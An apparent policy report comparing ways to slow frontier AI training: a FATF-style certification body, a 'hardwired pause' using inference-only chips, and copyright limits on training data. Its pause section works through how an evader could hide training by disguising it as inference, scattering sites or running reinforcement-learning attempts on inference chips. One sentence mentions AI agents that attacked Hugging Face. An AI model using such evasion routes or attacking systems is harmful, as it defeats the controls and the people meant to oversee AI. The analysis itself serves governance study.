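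These countries have some power, because American companies cannot easily replace Dutch lithography machines or Taiwanese factories. But using it would be expensive. In the invented example, the country had 10 units of trade with certified states and 4 with the uncertified one. If the uncertified state is the United States, those figures might be reversed, and the country would lose less by giving up its certificate. Washington could also retaliate by withholding chips and models.

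FATF's record offers little reassurance. It has never listed the United States or China, and Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses from grey-listing fell mainly on emerging economies. Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that lists work when the assessor is credible and the countries it monitors compete for capital. The United States is in a stronger position than small countries competing for foreign investment, because it has most of the computing power that others want.

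China could also turn to a rival organisation. It announced a World AI Cooperation Organization with 38 countries in 2026, according to Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*. That body focuses on helping developing countries use AI, but it could later issue its own certificates. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) concluded that AI was too varied, and world politics too complicated, for any single global body to manage.

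### Weak standards and laws on paper

Requiring consensus would probably keep the standards low, because the United States or China could block any rule that would seriously slow its own companies. Trager wants both countries to obey the same rules as everyone else, but unless a state loses its vote on its own case, either could also block its own listing.

States could still demand more than the minimum, as they do in aviation. After a Russian charter plane from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh crashed in 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from the resort without waiting for an international decision. Standards can also rise quickly after a shock. Trager notes that FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. For AI, the shock might be an accident that the standards were meant to prevent.

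Even a strict standard does little if governments ignore it. All 194 UNESCO member states adopted its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, but Perfil reports that they have carried it out unevenly. FATF's tests of effectiveness are meant to detect uneven implementation, and Trager and colleagues would use similar tests for AI. These would work better for a rule requiring incident reports, which leave records, than for a rule that people must be able to stop a self-improving model.

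Secret government projects are a bigger gap. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* questions whether Washington would accept a freeze if it couldn't confirm that Beijing was complying. A standards body could confirm that China had passed a law, but not that a military laboratory was obeying it. Trager concedes that the plan cannot match nuclear inspections or stop secret state programmes without chip tracking and site visits. He hopes a global register of computing power would prepare the way for stricter checks.

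### How much slower than a licence

A certificate, unlike a licence, affects a training run only through national law. The example run, which MIRI's draft would ban, might not be delayed in a certified state that required only incident reports and a way to shut the model down. A state with a 75-day wait might delay each new model by 25 days, yet both states could hold the same certificate. If the body required national licences, as Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023, it could slow training as much as a treaty licence, but only if every important regulator was willing to refuse licences.

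Timing is another difference. Governments might create the body within months, but FATF published its first blacklist in 2000, eleven years after its founding. Its current round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, will take nearly six years, enough time for about two dozen consecutive 90-day training runs. An AI body could read a new law within days, but it would have to watch the regulator handle several training runs to tell whether the law was working.

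## Ending production of chips that can train frontier models

MIRI's draft treaty would leave most of the world's AI chips in place and have inspectors check what the chips compute. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed replacing the chips instead. Under their "hardwired pause", states would end production of chips that can train frontier models, allow production of chips that only run approved models, and phase out the existing stock. Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician Will Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarised the plan in the Indian newspaper Mint. They believe a global pause could last a decade or more. They argue only that a pause is feasible, which Amodei denies, and leave the decision on whether to pause to policymakers.

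### Why a chip can run a model but not train it

Training a model takes more memory than running it, because the chips must also store corrections to the parameters and running averages of earlier corrections. Training takes about 16 bytes per parameter with common methods, while a finished model can often run with its parameters rounded to half a byte each. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore need 16 terabytes in training and half a terabyte afterwards. Nvidia's B200 chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), so the model would fill 84 chips in training and three when finished. Training also needs very fast links between chips, because they constantly exchange updates.

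An inference-only chip could leave out the fast links between chips and the number formats precise enough to hold the small corrections made during training. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Holliday says the chip would restrict the operations needed for training, and that manufacturers could also make it run only models that had passed safety standards.

A chip designed to be good at inference would not be enough, because skilled programmers might still get a programmable one to train slowly. Training and inference both consist mostly of matrix multiplication, which any inference chip does well. Groq designed its chips for inference, and Nvidia reportedly spent $20 billion to get access to the technology (*The End of the Foundation Model Era*, 2026). But Nvidia wanted fast, cheap answers, and a chip can provide those while still being usable for training.

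Manufacturers can prevent a chip from being used for training by building a model's weights into the circuit. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) describes a way to encode the weights in the chip's metal wiring, which the owner can't change. The chip also saves the time that an ordinary chip spends fetching weights. A B200 reads eight terabytes a second, so it takes 24 milliseconds to read its full memory. If a model fills that memory, the B200 has to do this for every token, which limits it to about 42 tokens a second when it serves one user at a time. A hardwired chip skips this step, but it must still store and move its record of the conversation, so the savings from read-only weights are likely to be limited, according to *Physical Foundation Models*.

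A hardwired model also goes out of date. Users can still give it recent documents, but the developer can't retrain it if someone discovers that it writes insecure code or helps with biological weapons. The developer would have to filter its answers or scrap the chips. A small writable memory would allow corrections, but would also give the owner something to train. With programmable chips, a regulator could approve a corrected model and operators could load it, but the owner might break the lock that restricts the chips to approved models.

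Model-specific chips already exist, but frontier models change so quickly that few customers want such chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday expect that a pause would make the chips more attractive.

### Who could refuse supply

Advanced chip factories depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML gets the mirrors for them from a single German firm, Zeiss. Each machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so one would be very hard to smuggle. *Building the pause button*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, puts the price of a machine at $200 million and notes that the Dutch government already requires export permits.

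| Stage | Main suppliers | States that could refuse | What else would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors and lithography machines | Zeiss, ASML | Germany, Netherlands | New factories for all advanced chips |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, Siltronic | Japan, Germany | Most chips of any kind |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | United States | Little outside AI, if limited to training chips |
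| Printing the circuits | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea | Phone and computer chips, unless inspectors separate them |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Many inference chips |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory to processor | Mainly TSMC | Taiwan | Many inference chips |

Refusing to sell new lithography machines would not stop a factory that already has them. To stop production quickly, Taiwan and South Korea would have to forbid TSMC and Samsung to make training chips. PauseAI says the Dutch-made lithography machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case someone invades Taiwan. Using the switches would also stop production of phone chips and the inference-only chips that the plan needs.

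Memory and packaging are more precise targets than advanced logic chips. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). A shortage of high-bandwidth memory would therefore hurt AI companies and largely spare phone makers. But it would also restrict inference, because most large inference chips use the same memory.

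States would probably have to control which chip designs each factory makes. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips. Telling two AI chips apart would be harder, and inspectors would need to see designs that Nvidia and its competitors guard closely. But there are few factories to inspect. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that each costs tens of billions of dollars and relies on know-how that is hard to copy. *The Closing Window* (2026) says new production is much easier to track than chips already sold, unless someone invents a way to make AI chips without such large factories.

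### What an evader would need

Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If it used 100,000 B200s for 150 days, the training took 15 million chip-days. An evader who wanted to go well beyond Astra by using ten times as much computation would need 150 million chip-days, or 411,000 B200s running for a year. Each B200 draws about 1,000 watts, so with the same allowances for servers and cooling as before, these chips would require about 810 megawatts. Over two years, the evader could use half as many chips and half the power.

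The evader could try to disguise the fleet as a data centre doing inference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that the best such disguise avoided detection by a power meter for a day in about one in seven runs, but required 93% more computation. With that increase, the evader would need about 793,000 chips to finish training within a year.

A secret site would escape official metering, but it has to be small enough to hide. With 10,000 B200s, drawing about 20 megawatts, the same run would take 41 years at today's training efficiency, though better algorithms would shorten this. The table shows how many chips an evader would need to finish the run in one year, depending on when it starts and how fast training becomes more efficient.

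| Years into the pause | Efficiency triples every year | Efficiency rises 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 411,000 chips (810 MW) | 411,000 chips (810 MW) |
| 2 | 46,000 chips (90 MW) | 183,000 chips (360 MW) |
| 4 | 5,100 chips (10 MW) | 81,000 chips (160 MW) |
| 6 | 560 chips (1.1 MW) | 36,000 chips (71 MW) |
| 10 | 7 chips (14 kW) | 7,100 chips (14 MW) |

If 10,000 B200s are as hard to hide as Scher and colleagues expect 10,000 H100s to be, an evader could secretly train a model beyond Astra after about three and a half years if algorithmic progress continues at its historical threefold rate, or after about nine years at the slower rate. By this test, a ten-year pause is believable only if algorithmic progress slows a great deal. Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge that the pause's length depends on gains in training efficiency, and they assume that the United States and China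 both take part and can verify each other's compliance.

A shortage of chips might well slow progress, as it might under MIRI's cap. Holliday points out that the shortage would hold back AI models too, since a model running on inference-only chips can't train its successor. But such a model could still suggest better algorithms to people who have hidden training chips. *AI breakout time* argues that the more capable the models are when a pause begins, the less time an evader needs to build something dangerous.

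*Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that any such policy may have a breakdown point, a number of chips below which governments can no longer detect illegal training. Evaders reach that point when training requires fewer chips than they can hide. Chip failures would not help governments much. If a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year while efficiency tripled, the remaining chips could still do 2.7 times as much as the whole fleet did the year before.

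### Existing chips, smuggling and scattered sites

The proposal acknowledges that countries might not sustain a pause without a thorough census of existing chips. Fithian expects the census to find the vast majority of them, because businesses leave records when they buy equipment and claim tax deductions for it. Smugglers don't file tax records, however, and those records are less useful for finding chips that a government itself is hiding.

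The census would have to miss very few chips. Suppose the world has ten million chips as powerful as a B200. If the census misses 4% of them, the missing chips are almost enough for the evader's run. After two years of threefold annual gains, an evader would need less than half a percent. Stopping production would at least limit smugglers to trading old chips. But the price of those chips would rise, giving owners more reason to hide them from the census.

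The evader might also divide the fleet into 411 sites, each with 1,000 chips and a power draw of about two megawatts. The sites would have to exchange updates over ordinary data lines. If the model has a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, one full exchange takes about 27 minutes at ten gigabits a second. Doing this after every batch would make training impractically slow, but each site can run hundreds of batches between exchanges, and engineers can compress the updates.

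Scattering the chips makes each site harder to detect from outside, but the evader must still obtain just as many chips. It also requires more landlords, technicians and deliveries, any of which could expose the evader. If each site had a 99% chance of staying secret, independently of the others, the chance that all 411 did would be about 1.6%. Secrecy would become easier as algorithms improved. At a threefold improvement each year, the evader would need only about five such sites after four years.

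### Reinforcement learning on inference chips

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord distinguishes inference for outside customers from inference used in a company's own training, such as a model's attempts at tasks in reinforcement learning. Someone evading the rules could run these attempts openly on inference-only chips and use secret training chips only to update the model. If the attempts took 80% of the computation, the one-year run beyond Astra would need about 82,000 training chips instead of 411,000.

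Restricting each chip to approved models would close much of this gap. Once the evader had updated the model, the restricted chips could not run the new version. They could still produce attempts from the original, but these would become less useful as the updated model differed more from the original. An inference-only chip that can run any model would not offer this protection. Even with the restriction, an evader could train a different model on the approved model's best answers.

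The loophole is larger during the changeover, when operators would still be using training-capable chips for inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* proposes wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that nobody could copy out a newly trained version of a model before it was erased. It guesses that developers would need at least a year to get around measures like this, unless AI greatly sped up their research.

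Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying mainly on checks that chips run only inference. She describes an alternative of verifying training itself, for example by checking that a run stays below a FLOP limit. This is probably harder, but it would let some training continue.

### China's factories

China has come closest to building the whole chip supply chain at home. Fithian says that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign parts. He adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, so it would struggle today to secretly assemble enough to advance the frontier. The threefold rate would erode that barrier within a few years.

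A refusal to join is a bigger problem than cheating. The plan studied assumes that both countries want to pause, provided each can verify that the other has done so. Fithian thinks that if China openly kept building, other states could slow it a lot but would find it much harder to impose a pause on a superpower. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* says China's protected home market and vast production capacity would help its chipmakers recover from an embargo. China also refines most of the world's rare earths, so it could withhold them in response.

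Holliday believes the United States could pause alone for a while and that this might encourage China to consider joining. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American models, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't follow American work. It concludes that the United States could slow down without necessarily losing its lead. Those figures would allow a short American pause, but nothing close to ten years. The US government also isn't close to cutting off the supply of chips. President Trump decided in December 2025 to license exports of certain advanced chips, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026).

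### Lost benefits and scientific preserves

People could keep using today's models, probably at a lower price as factories made more inference-only chips. They would lose any gains in medicine or productivity that better models could have brought. The authors answer the complaint that the pause would slow the advance of AI by saying that this "is the point."

They would still allow scientific preserves, which are research sites under international control where scientists could use training-capable chips for declared and open work. Scientists there might train a model that predicts how proteins fold. Someone would have to decide which projects qualify, and the United States and China could disagree about those decisions, as they could about licences under MIRI's treaty.

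A preserve's host country would also have an incentive to seize it. A government that seized a preserve with 50,000 B200s would need about eight years to complete the run beyond Astra with today's algorithms, but only 11 months if algorithmic efficiency had first tripled each year for two years. To reduce this risk, negotiators could keep each preserve small or put it in a country that could not easily defend it against the other countries.

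The companies that own the approved models would have no new competitors for ten years. The proposal acknowledges that they could become privileged monopolists and calls for regulators to limit their market power.

Cheap inference also has dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models OpenAI had already trained, and a country with many more inference chips could run far more of them at once. Safety standards for approved models would reduce this risk only if tests could detect such behaviour.

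### Keeping the pause and ending it

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday expect governments to resist cheating because they would be in a repeated game, where a country that trained in secret might gain at first but would lose the benefits of cooperation once the others found out. They think the record of nuclear containment makes an agreement worth trying. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* credits American power for much of that record, arguing that most allies went without nuclear weapons because the United States promised to defend them.

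The repeated-game argument has a more basic weakness if superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, because the others might have no chance to retaliate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a pause holds only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance, and that this time shrinks if computing power keeps growing. The hardwired pause would preserve more of this time than an agreement that only forbids large training runs, because it would shrink the supply of training chips, but improving algorithms would still reduce the time available.

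Fewer training chips would also reduce the risk of a compute overhang, in which developers use a stockpile of chips to leap ahead as soon as a pause ends. But in the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), if nobody learns anything from a pause without growth in computing power, the pause only adds exposure to the dangers of existing models. Safety researchers often have to train models to test their ideas, so under this plan much of that learning would have to happen in the preserves.

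## Limits on training with copyrighted works

Copyright law could slow training by cutting the supply of text, much as the hardwired pause would by cutting the supply of chips. Developers train on books, news articles and web pages that mostly belong to other people, and the owners have brought 142 lawsuits in the United States, according to *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026). Matthew Butterick represents the plaintiffs in eight of them. The courts have not yet settled whether developers need permission. If developers do need it, the effect on training depends largely on whether owners can keep their works out of a model or only collect a fee.

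### Fair use and Anthropic's library

American law generally forbids copying a protected work without permission, but it allows fair use, a defence that the person who made the copy has to prove. Judges weigh four factors: why someone copied the work, what kind of work it is, how much they took, and whether the copying hurts the market for it.

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over its use of books to train Claude. According to the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022 to avoid what Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog". In 2024 it began buying printed books instead, spending many millions of dollars on millions of copies. It had the bindings cut off and the pages scanned, then added the files to a permanent library from which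 its engineers picked texts for training.

Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use because its purpose was "exceedingly transformative", meaning very different from the authors' own. The nature of the works counted against Anthropic, which had chosen the books for the quality of their writing. But the US Copyright Office's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC* explains that the amount copied was reasonable because training requires a lot of good text, even if it does not require any particular book. The authors did not claim that Claude gave users copies of their work, which could have harmed the market for it. Alsup also held that they had no right to a market in training licences, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend.

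Scanning the printed books was fair use too, since Anthropic had bought the paper copies and only replaced them with digital ones. Keeping the pirated books in the library was not fair use. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) points out that Alsup did not decide whether a company could pirate a book, train on it and then delete it, because Anthropic had kept its pirated copies for other uses too.

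Anthropic settled a copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 works, before legal fees and before authors and publishers divide the money. A trial could have cost Anthropic far more. American law sets damages of at least $750 per infringed work in most cases and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so damages for these works could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. The settlement does not cover what Claude writes, and owners of works not on the settlement's list can still sue.

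### Harm to the market for books

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court, the US District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled for Meta in a similar case over its training of Llama models on pirated books. But he wrote in the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

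Chhabria argues from the purpose of copyright, which is to preserve people's incentive to create. A model trained on books can help anyone produce similar books very quickly. A reader who buys a romance novel written by a model may not buy one written by a person, even if the model copied nobody's sentences. Training can therefore dilute the market for the books a model learned from, and fewer people will write if they earn less from it. Chhabria expected famous novelists to lose little and people who write gardening guides or lesser-known biographies to lose much more.

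Alsup had rejected this argument by comparing training to teaching schoolchildren to write, which also leads to competing books. Chhabria answered that no pupil can produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. His answer is stronger on the facts, but he lacked evidence of dilution in the case before him. The thirteen authors who sued Meta barely mentioned dilution, and Meta's expert found no discernible effect on their sales shortly after the release of Llama 3. Chhabria's ruling applies only to those thirteen authors.

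Future plaintiffs would also have to distinguish the harm caused by training on their books from the harm the model would have caused anyway. Chhabria wanted to compare the actual market with one in which models exist but were not trained on copyrighted books. If a model trained without those books could write romance novels almost as well, training on them did little harm.

The case continues over a claim that Meta uploaded pirated books to others while downloading them. The authors want the federal appeals court for the western states to review the ruling on piracy, according to Mondaq's *AI Litigation Roundup*.

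### The first appeal, and the government's brief for OpenAI

A federal appeals court considered fair use in AI training for the first time on 29 September 2026, in Thomson Reuters' lawsuit against the start-up ROSS Intelligence. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points in a judgment. ROSS trained a rival search tool on about 25,000 memos that a contractor had prepared using Westlaw's headnotes, and the court ruled that this was not fair use.

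| Factor | Anthropic (training) | Meta | ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For the developer | For the developer | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | For the developer |
| Amount copied | For the developer | For the developer | Against |
| Effect on the market | For the developer | For the developer, for lack of evidence | Against |

The court held that ROSS's search tool did much the same job as Westlaw, so the use was hardly transformative. ROSS could also have trained on the judgments, which are free. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* quotes the court's reply that "ease is not a justification for copying."

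Two points in this ruling could hurt developers of frontier models. The first could apply to Anthropic, which also copied because that was cheaper. Alsup found that it could have trained without any books if it had spent more on staff writers, engineers and electricity. Second, Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* reports that the court counted the harm to a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Both California judges had refused to count lost licence fees. However, the court distinguished ROSS's tool, which only found existing passages, from models that write new text. It called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", according to National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*.

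In the largest pending case, The New York Times and others are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI asked the court on 4 September to rule that pre-training on news articles is fair use, and the court had not ruled by 5 November, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). *More Amicus Briefs Flood NYT, OpenAI Copyright Case* (Schliep, 2026) reports that actors, writers' groups, law professors and politicians have filed briefs on both sides.

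The US government supported OpenAI in a brief on 1 September, though the court need not follow it (The Straits Times, *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case*). The government called the dilution theory "deeply flawed", arguing that courts should judge training separately from whatever a model later writes, and that works in the same genre do not cause the kind of harm that copyright law recognises (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). The copyright scholar Matthew Sag mostly agrees with the brief and endorses the separation between training and output (Sag, 2026, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*).

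Separating the copying done in training from the finished product makes sense for a laboratory that never publishes its model's output, but it is harder to accept for a company that copies books to sell a writing tool. In the ROSS case, the appeals court considered the two together. It counted the finished product's threat to Westlaw even though users never saw a headnote.

The Copyright Office, which advises Congress, had been more cautious than the rest of the government. In 2025 it concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, depending on the source of the works and the model's purpose and outputs, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation*.

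### Memorised lyrics and the European opt-out

European courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from. In November 2025, a court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, holding that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that their parameters therefore contained copies. The same month, the High Court in London ruled in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that an image model "which does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works" cannot be an infringing copy (Tobitt, 2025, *Publishers versus AI*). The evidence partly explains the difference, since ChatGPT could repeat the lyrics almost word for word.

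EU law gives developers more certainty than American law does. A 2019 directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for data mining unless the owner has opted out. For online works, the opt-out must be machine-readable. The AI Act also requires developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. But copies of an author's work may appear on other websites even if she opts out on her own, and opting out later does not remove the work from a model that has already been trained.

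### Bills that would require consent or disclosure

Hawley and Blumenthal, whose testing bill would require developers to submit models to the Department of Energy, also introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act in July 2025. It would let people sue companies that train on their copyrighted works or personal data without express consent. They could win damages or a court order to stop. The bill would matter most if courts decide that training is fair use, because copyright law would then give owners no power to refuse.

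California's AB 412 would require developers to identify and disclose the registered copyrighted works in their training data. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued on Techdirt in June 2026 that nobody could comply. The Copyright Office has no list of works that a computer can check against a dataset, and a software company can register code without revealing it. He also doubts the bill is needed, because copyright owners are already suing.

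Those lawsuits show why owners want disclosure, though. When the authors asked Anthropic what it had copied, it said counting all the copies would be impossible. It had handed over a spreadsheet of what went into its training data but later took it back. An author who can't afford a lawsuit has even less chance of finding out. A law could avoid much of Mullin's objection by requiring developers to disclose the datasets and websites they used rather than the legal status of every item.

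In December 2024, the British government proposed an opt-out system like the EU's. Musicians and authors protested, and ministers dropped it as their preferred option without settling on another.

| Rule | May the developer train if the owner says nothing? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fair use, as Alsup applied it | Yes, on copies it acquired lawfully | Trial court ruling |
| EU directive and AI Act | Yes | In force |
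| UK opt-out plan | Yes | No longer the preferred option |
| Hawley–Blumenthal consent bill | No | Not passed; lapses on 3 January 2027 |
| California's AB 412 | The bill only requires disclosure | Before a state Senate committee in June 2026 |

Only the consent bill would stop developers from using a work if they can't find its owner or the owner never replies. California's two-year legislative session ended on 31 August, so any bill that had not passed by then must be reintroduced.

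### What licences would cost a frontier developer

The example run from the first section costs about $4.8 million a day in chip rental, or $430 million in all. Anthropic's settlement would pay for about 312 days of the same cluster. But the settlement was compensation for piracy, and under Alsup's ruling a developer can buy a copy of each book instead. If a used copy costs $10 to buy and scan, 482,000 books cost about as much as one day of chip rental.

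Owners would want much more than that for a licence. A developer could pay the settlement's $3,000 per work for its best books, but not for every web page in a training run. For a book of 130,000 tokens, $3,000 is 2.3 cents a token, and at that rate the 52 trillion tokens in the example run would cost $1.2 trillion. All 482,000 works together would supply about 63 billion tokens, roughly 0.1% of the run.

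Meta's own plans are a better guide to what a licence might cost. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences, before Meta gave up on the negotiations. To see how much a bill of that size might slow a developer, suppose that its budget is fixed, so that every dollar for licences is a dollar less for chips. Frontier runs have grown about fourfold a year. If licences take a share *f* of the budget, the developer can only afford the size of run that it could otherwise have afforded some time earlier:

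delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − *f*)) ÷ ln 4

The table compares the chip budget for the example run with an assumed $5 billion budget for the model's whole development.

| Licence bill | Delay on a $430 million budget | Delay on a $5 billion budget |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 6 days | Half a day |
| $100 million | 70 days | 5 days |
| $300 million | 10 months | 16 days |
| $1.5 billion | The developer can't afford the run | 94 days |

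The right-hand column is closer to a frontier developer's situation, but even it probably overstates the delay. Investors may cover the extra cost, and a developer can use the same licences for several models. Meta expected its generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, so $100 million would be negligible by comparison. Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against developers would stop the technology. According to The Insider's *Минюст США поддержал обучение ИИ на защищенных авторским правом текстах*, the government likewise argues in its brief only that paid licensing would slow innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage, not that it threatens the industry's existence.

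Finding copyright owners could take AI developers longer than raising the money to pay them. Meta found that authors, rather than publishers, usually hold the right to license books for AI training, and no organisation negotiates for all authors. If each negotiator closed five deals every working day, 100 negotiators would need almost four years to license 482,000 works one at a time.

A collective licence, under which one body sets terms for all its members, would remove most of that delay. In March 2026 the White House suggested that Congress allow copyright owners to bargain together without breaking antitrust law. Record companies have already settled lawsuits against the music generators Suno and Udio in return for licensing deals. As such deals become routine, copyright slows AI training less, though it compensates creators better.

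### When a court could stop training or destroy a model

An injunction would slow training more than a fee, because the developer could not pay to continue unless the copyright owner agreed. But American courts usually refuse injunctions if money can repair the harm. In March 2025 a California judge declined to bar Anthropic from training on song lyrics during a lawsuit by music publishers, because the publishers had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm. Another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, expects a developer that loses on fair use to end up paying for a licence, and would make it stop only if it cannot or will not pay.

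Some copyright owners would refuse to license their work at any price. Thomson Reuters declined to license Westlaw's content to ROSS, a would-be competitor, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). ROSS no longer operates, so copyright can help put a small developer out of business if it depends on one owner. Frontier developers draw on so many sources that very few owners could have that effect on them.

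Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies. In its original complaint, The New York Times asked for the destruction of every OpenAI model that contains its articles. The disagreement between the Munich and London courts matters here because a judge can hardly order a model destroyed as an infringing copy if it isn't a copy. Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models retained compressed copies of the books, but his ruling on training meant he never had to decide what to do about those copies. In the settlement, Anthropic promised to destroy its pirated files but kept its models.

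If a court did order the destruction of the model from the example run, the developer would have to remove the disputed works from its data and train again, which would take 90 days and $430 million in chips. That penalty is heavier than most of the licence bills above, but it would probably come too late. Between December 2023, when the Times sued OpenAI, and November 2026, OpenAI could have completed nearly twelve 90-day runs in a row. At fourfold annual growth, frontier runs would have become about 50 times larger over the same period. By then, the models in the complaint had little commercial use.

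Destruction orders are even less effective against models that anyone can download. Meta has released its Llama models this way, so an order against Meta would not reach the copies on other people's computers. An injunction against future training would be more effective than either kind of destruction, especially if it came early and covered training on synthetic text made with the older models.

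### Models trained only on openly licensed text

A developer without licences could still train on text that is in the public domain or that its authors have released for anyone to use. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, old books and transcripts. They used it to train two models with seven billion parameters each, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. Both performed about as well as models trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computation, such as the smallest versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2.

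The experiment shows that a developer can build a useful small model without using material whose owners might object. It does not show that the same is possible for frontier models. The larger of the two runs used about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, some 3,700 times less than the example run, and the resulting model matched models that were about two years old.

The collection is also too small for a frontier run. Its eight terabytes hold roughly two trillion tokens, at about four bytes each. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a developer can train on the same text about four times before repetition becomes much less useful than new text. Four passes would be equivalent to about eight trillion tokens, less than a sixth of the 52 trillion in the example. The developer could use the leftover computation to train a larger model, but would gain less from it than from a run with enough text.

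An opt-out rule leaves developers with much more material. Swiss universities trained Apertus, released in 2025, on 15 trillion tokens of publicly accessible text. They excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even where the text had been collected before the opt-out. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, so training it took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute in the example.

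Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues measured the effect of respecting opt-outs more directly in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025). They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. Leaving out those sites barely reduced the models' general knowledge, but leaving out the major scientific publishers reduced their knowledge of biomedicine. The effect might be greater for larger models, which can absorb more rare material, and more owners may have opted out since. Still, the results suggest that an opt-out rule would slow frontier training very little, while a rule that allowed only openly licensed text could slow it considerably until developers found substitutes.

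As openly licensed models improve, developers can more easily do without other people's books, and an author who sues will find it harder to prove that the use of her books, rather than AI in general, reduced her sales.

### Writing and practising instead of copying

Developers already have two substitutes for copyrighted text. One is synthetic data, which they generate with existing models to train new ones. A developer could use its current model to produce thousands of different explanations of a subject, then train the next model on them. Copyright doesn't cover facts or ideas, so the explanations wouldn't infringe unless they repeated protected passages.

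A strict law would have to address how the model that generated a training text was itself trained. If that model was trained on unlicensed books and the ban exempts its output, the developer can train new models on the output and keep most of the benefit. A ban that also covered every later model trained on the output would be much stronger, but regulators would have to trace training data through several generations of models. Every lawsuit would also have higher stakes, since a ruling against one old model could apply to all its successors.

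The other substitute is reinforcement learning. A model can learn to repair programs from automatic tests without training on more novels. As pre-training's share of the computation shrinks, limits on copyrighted works will restrict less of the total. Reinforcement learning still needs a model that has already learned language, but the leading companies have such models.

Alsup's finding about staff writers supports the same conclusion. Anthropic could have paid people to write good examples instead of copying books, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California suggested only that this would have cost more, not that it would have stopped Anthropic from building Claude. A strict rule could plausibly have delayed the first Claude by months or longer, but it would delay the next one much less because Claude can now write many of the examples itself.

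### Paying authors and slowing AI

Most people who want limits on training want them to protect creators. After the government filed a brief supporting OpenAI, a New York Times spokesperson accused the government of siding with a handful of AI companies against American creators, and said developers should pay for content. Chhabria worries that people will stop writing if they can't earn a living from it. Neither aim requires slowing AI, since a developer could satisfy both by paying every author and still finish its training run on time.

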